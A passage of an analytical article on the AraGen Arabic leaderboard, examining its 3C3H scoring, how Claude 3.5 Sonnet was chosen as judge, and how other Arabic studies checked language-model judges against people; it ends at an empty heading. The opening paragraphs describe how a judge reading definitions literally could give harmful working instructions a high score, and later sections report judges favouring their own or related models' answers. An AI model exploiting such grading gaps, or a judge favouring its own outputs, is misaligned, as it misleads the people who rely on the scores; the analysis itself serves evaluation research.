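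The intended result depends on how the judge interprets correctness. The published definition is factual accuracy with respect to the reference, and working instructions are factually accurate in the ordinary sense. A judge that applied this definition literally could mark them correct, complete, concise, helpful and honest. They would then score 5/6, or 0.83, even with the lowest harmlessness score. If the judge also applied the published definition of harmlessness literally, it would find nothing offensive or biased in them and give them a perfect score.

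The reference answer makes this unlikely. A judge given a refusal beside a set of instructions will probably detect the conflict, and the full judge prompt is more detailed than the one-line definitions. Still, the correctness decision provides most of the protection on safety questions. The harmlessness score adds very little because it can remove at most a sixth of the total. If safety questions now make up most of the test, as the published v3 scores suggest, the issue matters more in v3 than in the earlier sets.

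### How much correctness counts

The formula weights the six dimensions equally, but correctness counts for far more than a sixth of the score. When an answer changes from wrong to right, the model gains the point for correctness plus any points for the other five dimensions. For the brief answer about Kairouan, this raises the score from 0 to 1. No other dimension can change an answer's score by more than 1/6.

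Dividing a model's 3C3H score by its correctness gives the average score of its correct answers. On 12-24, this was 0.89 for OpenAI's o1, which led Inception's table in March 2025, and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in tenth place. One more correct answer was therefore worth nearly 0.9 of a point to either model. Qwen trailed o1 by about 20 points on 3C3H, and it would have closed about 18 of them if it had answered as many questions correctly as o1 and its replies had otherwise stayed the same.

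The 0.87 is also very close to the 0.875 for the long-winded answer above. A typical correct answer from these models lost points mostly for length. The rule makes the other columns follow correctness closely.

Large differences in style could still decide a ranking. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly but always gets 2 for conciseness would score 70%, the same as a model that answers 70% correctly with full marks on everything. A developer could therefore make up a ten-point deficit in accuracy by training a wordy model to be perfectly concise. Whether that is a reasonable trade-off depends on the use. A student checking historical facts would want the more accurate model, while someone reading answers on a small screen might accept a few more mistakes.

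The equal weights given to the criteria for correct answers are hard to defend. Three unnecessary paragraphs, an invented detail and an insulting remark can each bring one criterion's score down to 2, which lowers the overall score by 0.125. Few organisations would consider these faults equally serious. A ministry putting a chatbot on its website would worry much more about the insult, and a newspaper about the invented detail.

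Because the leaderboard publishes all six columns, a buyer can average them again with different weights. A newspaper could count honesty three times and leave out conciseness. Every wrong answer would still count as zero, so the new average couldn't show whether a model's mistakes were harmless. To find that out, the buyer would have to read the answers, which Inception has published for 12-24.

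## Choosing the judge: AraGen's own tests

Most of a 3C3H score depends on correctness, as judged by a single language model. Before the launch, AraGen's makers compared five candidate judges and reported the results in Hugging Face's launch post. The candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its cheaper variant GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper, weaker Claude 3 Haiku, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. AraGen's makers also tried a jury, which combined the scores of several judges.

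All five models date from 2024, and none specialises in Arabic. Developers have released much stronger models since, but the published scores on 12-24 and 03-25 still depend on this choice of judge.

AraGen's makers ran four tests to check whether a judge agreed with a person, gave the same scores when asked again, favoured its own answers, and wrote comments that made sense.

### Agreement with one human rater

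In the first test, AraGen's makers compared each judge's scores with a human rater's. GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with the rater, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close behind, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Claude 3 Haiku reached only 0.06, so the makers left it out of the remaining tests.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a human and a judge each pass 60 of the same 100 answers. If the judge had picked its 60 at random, the two would both pass about 36 answers and both fail about 16, so they would agree on 52 without the judge having understood anything. Kappa is the share of the remaining 48 on which they also agree:

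κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.46 adds 22 answers to the 52, for a total of 74:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 47 | 13 |
| **Human fails** | 13 | 27 |

In this example the judge passes about a third of the answers that the human marked as failing. At Haiku's 0.06, the judge and the human would agree on 55 answers, barely more than the 52 expected by chance.

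The table doesn't show whether the judge or the human was wrong when they disagreed. If the human was always right, the judge was wrong on 26 of every 100 answers. If both were wrong equally often and independently of each other, each was wrong on about 15.

The 60% pass rate is hypothetical, and the result depends on it. If both raters passed 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same kappa of 0.46 would mean they agreed on about 90%. AraGen's developers report neither the pass rates nor the number of answers in the test.

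AraGen's makers also don't explain how they turned graded scores into categories. Ordinary kappa counts exact matches between categories such as "pass" and "fail". The test used 3C3H scores, which can take 22 values for a single answer, either zero or one of 21 evenly spaced values from 1/6 to 1. If they treated each value as a category, a judge that gave 4 for conciseness where the human gave 5 would count as disagreeing completely, and a kappa of 0.46 would be fairly good. If they sorted the scores into two or three broad groups, 0.46 would be mediocre. They also don't mention whether they used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

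### What a kappa of 0.46 does to a ranking

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models properly, because some of its mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that, in English, GPT-4's ratings matched people's much better after averaging.

In the example above, if the human is always right, the judge passes 78% of good answers and 33% of bad ones. A model with 80% good answers would then get a pass rate of 69%, and a model with 60% good answers would get 60%. The better model still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 9. A true gap of five points would shrink to about two, which is easily lost among other sources of error.

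This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. If it scores one company's style more leniently, the mistakes no longer cancel out, and adding more questions doesn't help.

### One rater is too few

AraGen's makers acknowledged that 0.46 was a low figure to base a decision on. They argued that it is hard to agree with a single person because people have different biases, and that the result was still a meaningful sign of how the judge might agree with a larger, more varied group.

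The judge might well agree more often with a group's majority verdict than with one person's, because the majority is usually less erratic. But with only one rater, there is no way to tell whether the disagreement came from the judge, from that rater's habits or from questions on which Arabic speakers would differ.

*XYBench* (2026) shows how a second human rater would have helped to separate these explanations. It tests how models answer questions that contain a misconception, and it had human annotators and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess the same answers. The annotators agreed perfectly with each other on what an answer emphasised, but the judge's agreement with them was only about 0.59 to 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The disagreement therefore came from the judge. The paper still describes human–model agreement as "commensurate with human-human agreement",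 which is too generous for that criterion. If AraGen had used a second human rater and the two people had also reached only 0.46, the judge would have looked as good as a person.

Judges have agreed with people much more closely in other tests. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human raters and found a kappa of 0.79 for Llama 3.1 405B, which came fourth of the five in AraGen's test. For *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, annotators labelled 390 dialogues as safe or unsafe. Kappa with the annotators was 0.78 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 5.

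These figures aren't directly comparable with AraGen's, because labelling a dialogue safe or unsafe is simpler than giving an Arabic answer six scores, and the figures may have been calculated differently. Still, they make it harder to treat a figure below 0.5 as normal for a language-model judge. *CompanionSafe* also put agreement with people first and used the judge that scored highest on it, while AraGen's makers chose the runner-up, mainly because of the next two tests.

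### Scoring the same answers three times

A leaderboard needs a judge that gives a model roughly the same score each time. AraGen's makers had each judge score answers from three models in three separate runs. The models were Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 8B, the Arabic model AceGPT-v2-8B-Chat, and a 30-billion-parameter version of Inception's own Jais.

For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of the three scores, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. They then averaged the three deviations:

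| Judge | Average deviation | Mean score for Aya | Mean score for AceGPT | Mean score for Jais |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.0049 | 0.883 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0063 | 0.835 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0092 | 0.917 | 0.623 | 0.766 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0287 | 0.834 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0436 | 0.858 | 0.579 | 0.617 |

Sonnet was the most consistent single judge. GPT-4o-mini varied about seven times as much, equivalent to more than four points on a leaderboard that shows percentages.

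A small average deviation doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, however. Every judge put Aya first in every run, but AceGPT and Jais were close. These are the scores for AceGPT and Jais, in that order:

| Judge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7879 / 0.7750 | 0.7833 / 0.7750 | 0.7812 / 0.8070 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7917 / 0.8042 | 0.7354 / 0.7604 | 0.7313 / 0.7215 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6932 / 0.6562 | 0.5521 / 0.6208 | 0.4917 / 0.5746 |
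| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.6477 / 0.7563 | 0.6188 / 0.7750 | 0.6021 / 0.7654 |
| Jury | 0.7953 / 0.7907 | 0.7697 / 0.7830 | 0.7789 / 0.7837 |

With Sonnet as judge, AceGPT was ahead of Jais in the first two runs and behind it in the third, but Jais has the higher average, 0.7857 against 0.7841. The order also changed between runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the jury. Only Llama, the most consistent single judge after Sonnet, ranked Jais ahead in all three runs.

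This matters because the leaderboard's judge scores each answer once. AceGPT came out slightly ahead in Sonnet's first run but behind in its third, so the conclusion drawn from a single run would depend on which run it was.

### A test of about twenty answers

Each of these runs almost certainly covered only about 20 answers per model. The launch post doesn't give the number, but it can be inferred from the scores. One point on a five-point scale is worth 1/24 of an answer's 3C3H score, so an average over 20 answers has to be a multiple of 1/480. Of the 36 scores that the four single judges produced, 28 match such a multiple to four decimal places, whereas about two would match by chance.

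With 20 answers, changing one from wrong to right typically raises the score by more than 0.04. AceGPT and Jais differed by less than that in all three of Sonnet's runs, so the flip in their order is unsurprising. It would matter less if the full question set separated the two models more clearly.

The eight scores that don't fit seem to come from runs with some answers missing. The third-run scores for Jais fit 19 answers with all four judges, and the first-run scores for AceGPT fit 11 with all four. GPT-4o's first score for Aya fits 18. Every judge gave AceGPT its highest score in the first run, which makes more sense if that run left out some of its worse answers. Part of the variation in the published table therefore probably comes from changes in the set of answers rather than from the judges.

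If we leave out the runs with missing answers, Sonnet's scores for the same model differ by at most 0.0021, equivalent to one point on one five-point scale for one answer. The largest difference is 0.019 for Llama, 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.060 for GPT-4o-mini. The conclusion that Sonnet was the most consistent single judge is sound, and the published figures probably understate its lead.

They may also overstate how much GPT-4o-mini's unsteadiness would have mattered. Random changes from one run to the next partly cancel out when averaged over more answers. If they are independent, GPT-4o-mini's average deviation of 0.0436 on 20 answers would fall to about 0.012 on the 279 questions of 12-24. That is still a lot for a ranking in which neighbouring models can be a point apart, but Inception could have reduced it further by running the cheaper judge several times and averaging the scores.

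More importantly, a consistent judge isn't necessarily an accurate one. A judge that gave every answer 0.8 would have a deviation of zero.

### The same answers, twenty points apart

Changing the judge affected the scores much more than repeating a run did. AceGPT averaged 0.579 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.784 with Sonnet, a gap of about 20 percentage points on what were supposed to be the same answers. The same two judges' scores differed by 17 points for Jais and only 2 for Aya, but Llama scored Aya 8 points higher than GPT-4o did.

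The size of the gaps between models also depended on the judge. All the judges ranked Aya first, Jais second and AceGPT third on average. But Sonnet put Jais only 0.2 points ahead of AceGPT, nearly a tie, while Llama put it 14 points ahead.

This test doesn't show which judge was right, because AraGen's makers didn't publish a human score for these answers. *Agent Seer* (2026), a study of AI agents, had the same problem when it repeated its scoring with a judge from another company. It had no third judge or human scores to compare against, so it concluded that neither judge could be considered correct on coherence and reported the absolute scores as dependent on the judge. AraGen's scores should be reported the same way. A 3C3H score of 78% is the score from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a particular prompt, and it makes little sense to compare it with a score from another judge.

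Inception helped choose the judge and also builds Jais, so the choice could have favored its own model. Of the single judges, Sonnet gave Jais its highest average, but it also gave AceGPT its highest. If Inception had wanted to make Jais look better than AceGPT, Llama would have been the obvious choice.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Language models often rate their own writing more highly than other judges do. For the third test, AraGen's makers had four models answer questions and then had each of them score all four sets of answers. The rows show who judged the answers, the columns who wrote them:

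| Judge | Sonnet's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Llama's answers | GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8432 | 0.7995 | 0.7943 | 0.6290 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8442 | 0.8025 | 0.7928 | 0.7222 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8244 | 0.7921 | 0.8100 | 0.6403 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8532 | 0.7810 | 0.7856 | 0.7093 |

The Llama that wrote answers was Inception's own copy, compressed to take up less memory.

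AraGen's makers concluded that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had the strongest self-bias, that Llama's scoring was balanced, and that Sonnet was the least biased. They found it notable that GPT-4o gave itself 0.8025, more than any other judge gave it. But Llama also scored itself higher than any other judge did, and its margin over the next-highest judge was 0.016, compared with 0.003 for GPT-4o.

A fairer measure compares a model's score for itself with the average from the other three judges. That still leaves out one thing, because some judges are more lenient with everybody. The last column below allows for this. It takes the model's average from all four judges, adjusts it for how high or low the judge scores all four models, and subtracts the result from the score that the judge gave itself:

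| Judge | Own score | Mean of the other judges | Difference | Difference after allowing for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7093 | 0.6638 | +0.045 | +0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8100 | 0.7909 | +0.019 | +0.024 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8025 | 0.7909 | +0.012 | −0.005 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8432 | 0.8406 | +0.003 | +0.012 |

GPT-4o-mini is the most biased on both measures, as AraGen's makers said. Llama is second on both, which doesn't fit their description of it as balanced. GPT-4o's self-bias is smaller than Llama's.

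The order of the last two is less certain. Sonnet has the smallest difference in the simple comparison, but it was also the strictest judge overall by a small margin, so its score for itself was more generous than it looks. GPT-4o was the most lenient, largely because of its high score for GPT-4o-mini. Without GPT-4o-mini's answers, Sonnet's adjusted difference falls to zero and GPT-4o's rises to +0.006. Sonnet's self-bias was therefore small at most. It is plausible that Sonnet was the fairest judge, but the data don't establish it, since differences of 0.01 could easily come from the particular answers in the sample.

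The self-bias test probably used only some of the final test's questions, or an earlier draft. Sonnet scored itself at 84.32% here, but Inception later gave the same version of Claude 78.74% on 12-24, again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

All four judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, and both OpenAI models gave it a higher score than it gave itself, so self-scoring can't explain its top rank in this comparison.

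### Favouring a relative

AraGen's makers wrote that GPT-4o-mini scored itself higher than the other judges did, but the table shows that GPT-4o gave it 0.7222, more than the 0.7093 GPT-4o-mini gave itself. They didn't discuss how this complicates the evidence of self-bias.

The two judges from outside OpenAI gave GPT-4o-mini 0.6290 and 0.6403. GPT-4o scored it nearly 0.09 above their average, a gap about twice the largest self-bias in the simple comparison. GPT-4o's high score raises the average of the "other" judges, which makes GPT-4o-mini's self-bias look smaller. Compared with the scores from Sonnet and Llama alone, GPT-4o-mini overrated itself by 0.075.

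This could be a preference for familiar style. The two models may also make the same mistakes, so that GPT-4o accepts an error it would have made itself. General leniency towards weak models is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o gave AceGPT a lower score than Sonnet did in the consistency test. GPT-4o-mini didn't favour GPT-4o in return. It gave GPT-4o 0.7810, the lowest score that model got from any judge.

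Sonnet could have a similar preference for other Claude models, but the test can't show it, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only Anthropic model whose answers the judges scored. The top ten models in Inception's table for 12-24 also include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) raises the same concern about its own Claude judges, which assessed text from their own model or family. It notes that self-preference could shift the labels in either direction, and that agreement between such judges shows only that the models agree.

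AraGen could have checked this with little extra work. It had already eliminated Claude 3 Haiku as a judge, but could have kept it as one of the models being judged and compared Sonnet's score for Haiku's answers with the scores from GPT-4o and Llama.

### Checking the comments

The fourth test checked the explanations that judges write before their scores. AraGen's makers called it a hallucination analysis, after the usual term for a model's invented statements, and ran it only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Human annotators read the judge's comments on a random 10% of the responses from each model and decided whether each comment followed the scoring rules and was logically consistent with the response and the reference answer.

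The annotators approved 100% of GPT-4o-mini's comments and 96.3% of Sonnet's. The other 3.7% of Sonnet's comments were empty because Anthropic's servers had returned error codes, and the annotators marked them as disagreements. Without the empty comments, Sonnet's approval rate was also 100%.

AraGen's makers called the task simple and the result expected, and concluded that the judges were highly reliable. But a test that both judges pass perfectly can't help anyone choose between them. It is also much easier to pass than the first test, in which the human and GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers and reached a kappa of only 0.46. In this one, the annotators read a finished explanation and checked whether it made sense. People are more likely to accept a reasonable argument than to reach the same conclusion themselves, especially when an answer is partly right.

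A judge can write good comments, which show that it understands its instructions, and still apply those instructions incorrectly. GPT-4o-mini gave AceGPT 0.552 in one run and 0.492 in the next, with about 20 answers each time, so at least some of those scores must have been wrong. Yet annotators rejected none of its comments in this test.

When a server error leaves the evaluation program without a result from the judge, the way the program handles it can affect the model's score. Repeating the request is harmless, but if the program counted an empty result as zero, an error rate of 3.7% would lower a score of 80% by about three points. Leaving the answer out would mean that models were scored on different sets of questions, as seems to have happened with Jais in the consistency test. AraGen's makers don't describe how they handled such errors in the leaderboard.

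### Why AraGen has no jury

AraGen's makers tested a jury, which seems a natural response to these problems because judges with different habits can correct each other. The jury was the most consistent option in the test, but they rejected it for three reasons, some stronger than others.

The simplest argument against a jury is cost. With the four judges left after the first test, scoring one model on AraGen-12-24 would take over 1,100 requests instead of 279. AraGen's makers considered this impractical at scale, although a jury would cost less on a test with so few questions than on most others.

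They also found that the jury and the single judges ranked the models identically, so the jury's extra requests seemed to add nothing. But the rankings can't have been identical for all the models they tested. In the self-bias table, GPT-4o and Sonnet ranked GPT-4o second and Llama third, while Llama and GPT-4o-mini reversed them, so no jury ranking of those four models could match all the single judges' rankings. The claim does fit the average scores of Aya, Jais and AceGPT, but three models, one of them clearly ahead, are a weak basis for giving up on juries.

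The third reason was bias. If several judges share a preference, a jury can inflate the scores of the models they prefer. AraGen's jury used a "vote then average" procedure, which could have this effect. Suppose three judges give an answer 0.9 and the fourth marks it incorrect, which scores 0. A plain average would be 0.675. If the judges first vote on correctness and only the majority's scores are averaged, the fourth judge's score is dropped and the answer gets 0.9.

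AraGen's makers don't give the details, but something like this would explain the jury's high scores. The four judges' simple average for AceGPT was 0.685, while the jury gave it 0.781. For Jais the figures were 0.733 and 0.786, and for Aya 0.861 and 0.883. The jury raised the weakest model's score the most, which is a drawback in a ranking because it narrows the gaps between models.

This is an argument against that way of counting votes and against putting related models on a jury, but not for using a single judge, whose preferences go into the ranking uncorrected. *Palm* (2025), an Arabic dataset, avoided part of the problem by averaging correctness scores from three judges made by different companies. AraGen's makers suggested similar improvements, such as adding smaller models trained on data from different cultures, or giving judges prompts that describe the same task from different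 linguistic and cultural perspectives. Either would make the judges less alike, and a jury's advantage comes from the differences between its judges.

### The decision for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AraGen's developers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge for its consistency, its minimal self-bias and its relatively high agreement with the human rater. They rejected GPT-4o-mini because its scores varied too much for a leaderboard that others should be able to reproduce.

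They wrote that all the experiments favoured Sonnet, which overstates the case. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better in the comparison with a person, and the comment check ended in a tie. Sonnet's clearest advantage was consistency, where only the jury beat it. It also had the smallest self-bias in the simple comparison.

Sonnet was still a sensible choice among the candidates. It agreed only slightly less with the human rater and gave much steadier scores, while the available evidence suggests that GPT-4o-mini would have favoured itself and perhaps models that resembled it. But the tests don't establish that Sonnet was good enough. Only the first test compared a judge's scores with a person's, and it was the weakest in design and result. The others could show that Sonnet was steady and didn't obviously favour itself, but such a judge can still be wrong about Arabic.

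Inception knew that its kappa analysis needed more work and promised further experiments on the judge's agreement with people in the releases planned for March and June 2025. It reported no new human ratings or tests of self-bias with the March release, and the June release didn't appear on schedule.

Inception's later page for v3 adds confidence intervals to the scores, but these don't test the judge's accuracy. They come from repeatedly resampling the results, which shows how much a score depends on the particular questions. A judge that made the same mistake every time would produce equally narrow intervals. *Jais 2* cites AraGen scores but adds no check of the judge. The 2024 comparison with one rater appears to be the only time AraGen's makers have published a comparison of the judge's scores with a person's.

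## Checking an Arabic judge against people

Several research groups have compared language-model judges with Arabic speakers, and most used more raters than AraGen's makers, who used one. These studies used different judges, prompts and questions from AraGen's, so their results show how well a judge can do on Arabic text, but not how accurate Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on AraGen.

### Why BALSAM switched to a judge

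Balsam, the Saudi index with private test sets, originally scored written answers with ROUGE and BLEU, two older measures that count the words and phrases an answer shares with the reference answer. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) reports the odd-looking result that SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, came first, far ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek V3.

A sample of the answers showed that SILMA was winning because its answers were short. When the reference answer was "Paris", SILMA wrote only the name, while other models put it in a reply of 25 words or more and got a lower score. Arabic spelling also caused problems because "the" is attached to the noun, so *kitab* ("book") and *al-kitab* ("the book") count as different words.

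The team then had three people rate 22 models' answers to 254 questions, about 20 from each category. Each person scored the correctness of every answer from 0 to 3 against the reference answer, for a total of 16,764 ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the models' replies, first extracting the actual answer from each one, then scoring it against the reference on the same scale.

Gemini's scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with the mean human rating across the categories. The correlation was 0.11 for ROUGE, 0.13 for BLEU, and 0.18 for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of an answer and a reference text. Gemini's correlation was highest on question answering, at 0.98, and lowest on creative writing and information extraction, both at 0.82. The team dropped the three older measures and kept Gemini as the judge.

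The change turned the ranking upside down. These are the positions of six models among the 21 that have an average score, leaving out translation:

| Model | By word overlap | By people | By Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILMA-9B | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Jais-family 13B-chat | 3 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 5 (tied) | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 (tied) | 2 (tied) | 5 |
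| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The same seven models lead the human ranking and the judge's ranking, though in a different order.

Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked seventh with human raters and second with a newer Gemini model as judge, possibly because the judge favoured a model from its own family. But the two rankings also cover different questions, since people rated only the sample and the judge scored all of the roughly 13,000. Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no connection to Google, also rose, from fifteenth to eighth.

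### What a correlation of 0.92 means

Al-Matham and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the raters' average better than the raters agreed with one another, at 0.75. An average of three people's ratings is steadier than one person's and so easier to agree with, so this result doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

The 0.92 was also probably calculated from model averages, not single answers, although the paper doesn't specify. ROUGE's correlation of −0.51 with human ratings on creative writing suggests this. It would be hard to explain why better single answers shared fewer words with the reference, but the result makes sense for model averages because some of the briefest models were also among the weakest. If we leave out the two models that people rated lowest, the published model averages for creative writing give −0.47, close to the paper's figure.

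If so, *BALSAM* is good evidence that a judge can rank Arabic models roughly as people do, but much weaker evidence about whether any particular mark is right. The judge also seems to have narrowed the gaps between models. Its averages ran from 0.90 to 2.03, about half the range of people's averages, which ran from 0.29 to 2.56. The different questions may account for part of this.

*BALSAM* also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges, and reports in a footnote that GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as Gemini did, while GPT-4o-mini did considerably worse. GPT-4o-mini had come first in AraGen's test, which used one rater. *BALSAM*'s result deserves more weight because it used three raters and thousands of answers. It makes AraGen's decision against GPT-4o-mini look better than AraGen's own agreement figures did.

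### Five judges on Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic

Correlation can't show whether a judge scores too high, because adding ten points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*.

Native speakers wrote 103 prompts, 70 in Egyptian and 33 in Iraqi Arabic, about half on culture and half on language. Each prompt came with a rubric that listed what a good answer should contain, with points for each item. After reading a model's answer, an expert also listed its mistakes and gave each one a penalty.

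One prompt asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes in everyday speech. The names come from the notes' colours, red and green. A perfect answer earns 37 points. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, missed both names, gave several wrong ones and scored −26 points, or −70% of the maximum.

Five judges graded the answers of three models, 302 in all, using the same rubrics but without seeing the expert's marks. No judge graded a model from its own company. The study reports two measures for each judge, both in percentage points:

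- The average deviation is the mean size of the gap between the judge's score and the expert's, ignoring its direction.
- The signed error is the mean of the same gaps with their plus and minus signs kept. A positive value means that the judge was lenient, and a negative one that it was strict.

If a judge scores one answer 10 points too high and the next 10 points too low, its average absolute deviation is 10 points and its average signed error is 0.

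| Judge | Answers graded | Average deviation | Signed error | Deviation, cultural prompts | Deviation, linguistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 302 | 10.21 | −1.12 | 12.20 | 8.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 199 | 10.61 | +3.32 | 12.04 | 9.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 302 | 11.35 | +6.10 | 12.64 | 10.04 |
| Qwen Plus | 300 | 12.42 | +6.56 | 13.33 | 11.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 204 | 13.03 | +2.01 | 15.37 | 10.59 |

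GPT-5.4 came closest to the experts. On the banknote question, its average deviation would be just under four points, the weight of one minor item. Its lead over Gemini is small, and the two judges graded different sets of answers. Both measures are needed because signed errors can cancel out. Grok 4.3 was too generous to some answers and too harsh on others, so its signed error is low even though its average deviation is the highest of the five.

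Every judge did worse on the cultural prompts. A judge can check a verb form against the rubric, but deciding whether a phrase sounds natural to an Iraqi requires something closer to a native speaker's intuition.

### Is the leniency real?

Four of the five judges were lenient, which Abdoli and colleagues treat as a systematic flaw in automated grading. Some of the leniency may come from the design of the rubrics. The experts added a penalty only for a mistake they had found, so the right mark for every penalty item was "error present". A judge could err on these items only by removing a penalty, which raised the score. GPT-5.4's signed error was slightly negative, so its strictness about required content must have outweighed any penalties it missed.

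Other studies found judges stricter than people. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) tested how well 19 models handle figurative language in Moroccan Arabic. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was given the reference answer and scored 13 of the models lower than people did. Leniency therefore seems to depend on the judge, the prompt and the scoring scheme, so leaderboard developers have to measure it for their own judge.

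The human scores in the Egyptian and Iraqi study have a weakness too, because only one expert graded each answer. The study reports that the Egyptian experts turned out to be more lenient than the Iraqi ones, recording fewer mistakes and passing more borderline answers. Models scored far better on the Egyptian prompts, but nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the experts' leniency.

Leniency distorts a ranking only when it differs between models. The study doesn't give signed errors for each model, so it doesn't show whether any judge would have changed the models' order.

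### Judges that agree with each other

Agreement between judges is easier to measure than agreement with people. *Palm*, an Arabic dataset, averaged scores from three judges, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Qwen 2.5 72B, which were given the reference answer and rated the correctness of each answer from 1 to 10. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores match, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

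That figure shows consistency, not accuracy, and the same is true of agreement between repeated runs of one judge. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) had a judge score answers to 100 prompts, half in Arabic and half in English, three times. The three rounds agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95). The paper says this supports the judge's reliability for comparing models, but stable scores alone can't show that.

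*Palm* included a human check in which at least three people scored each answer from five models, on 92 items in Modern Standard Arabic and 20 in each of four dialects. The raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the judges' scores, and the intraclass correlation among the raters was 0.67. The raters belonged to the team that wrote the dataset, so they knew the material well but may have shared the team's view of what counts as a good answer.

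Some Arabic evaluations don't check their judge against people. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one that compared none of its Arabic judgments with a person's or with a reference. That evaluation's evidence that its judge was reliable came from MT-Bench, an English test.

### Dialects, weak models and refusals

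A judge can correlate well with people overall and still disagree with them on one dialect. On *Palm*'s Egyptian dialect items, people gave AceGPT-v2-32B an average of 6.47 out of 10 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 4.15. The judges consistently put Claude among the leaders on dialect prompts, often with scores above 7. Twenty items are too few to show whether the people or the judges were right, but the gap is large enough to justify a separate check for each dialect a leaderboard is meant to cover.

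People disagree about dialect as well. In the Moroccan study, agreement among the human raters was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, and including the judge as another rater raised it to 0.62. By that measure, the judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But people preferred Atlas-Chat 27B, a model specialised in Moroccan Arabic, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge ranked the two in the opposite order.

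How closely a judge agrees with people also depends on the quality of the answers. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's for translations in Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic. The average gap was mostly below one point, but it was larger for Qwen3-8B, which produced worse translations than GPT-5 or ALLaM-7B. A leaderboard that checked its judge only on the top models could miss larger gaps on lower-ranked ones.

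Judges agree well with people when the decision is simple. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), people marked 1,800 short Arabic medical answers as correct or incorrect, and the model accuracies based on their marks correlated at 0.98 with those based on the judge's. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. In most languages, their decisions matched people's more than 85% of the time, and agreement in Arabic was consistently strong.

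The medical study also tested for self-bias, a judge's preference for its own answers. ChatGPT 5.2 held a similar rank whether people or the judge did the marking, and the paper concluded that the judge had no meaningful self-bias. Comparing ranks can miss this bias, since a judge could add several points to one model's score without changing its rank.

### What applies to AraGen

*BALSAM*, *Palm* and the Moroccan study are the closest match to AraGen because they gave the judge a reference answer. In all three, the judge followed people's ratings fairly well. These results make it plausible that AraGen's correctness scores, which make up the largest part of the 3C3H score, put models in roughly the right order, at least on questions with a settled answer in Modern Standard Arabic.

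There is much less evidence for the other five dimensions. *BALSAM* and *Palm* asked their human raters only about correctness. *BALSAM*'s judge scored only a short extract from each reply, so it usually didn't see the padding that AraGen's judge has to assess for conciseness.

These results give the least support to AraGen's honesty score, which depends on the judge detecting false statements that the reference answer doesn't mention. The judges in the Egyptian and Iraqi study had a list of the mistakes in each answer, which AraGen's judge doesn't have, and some still scored six points too high because they missed mistakes or gave credit for missing content.

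Neither *BALSAM* nor the Egyptian and Iraqi study tested whether a judge scores the same content differently when it comes in a longer reply. The second study found that Muse Spark often got the right dialect term but lost points for adding invented details. A long answer can therefore deserve a lower score, and only a controlled test can separate the effect of length from the effect of errors.

### A check that AraGen could run

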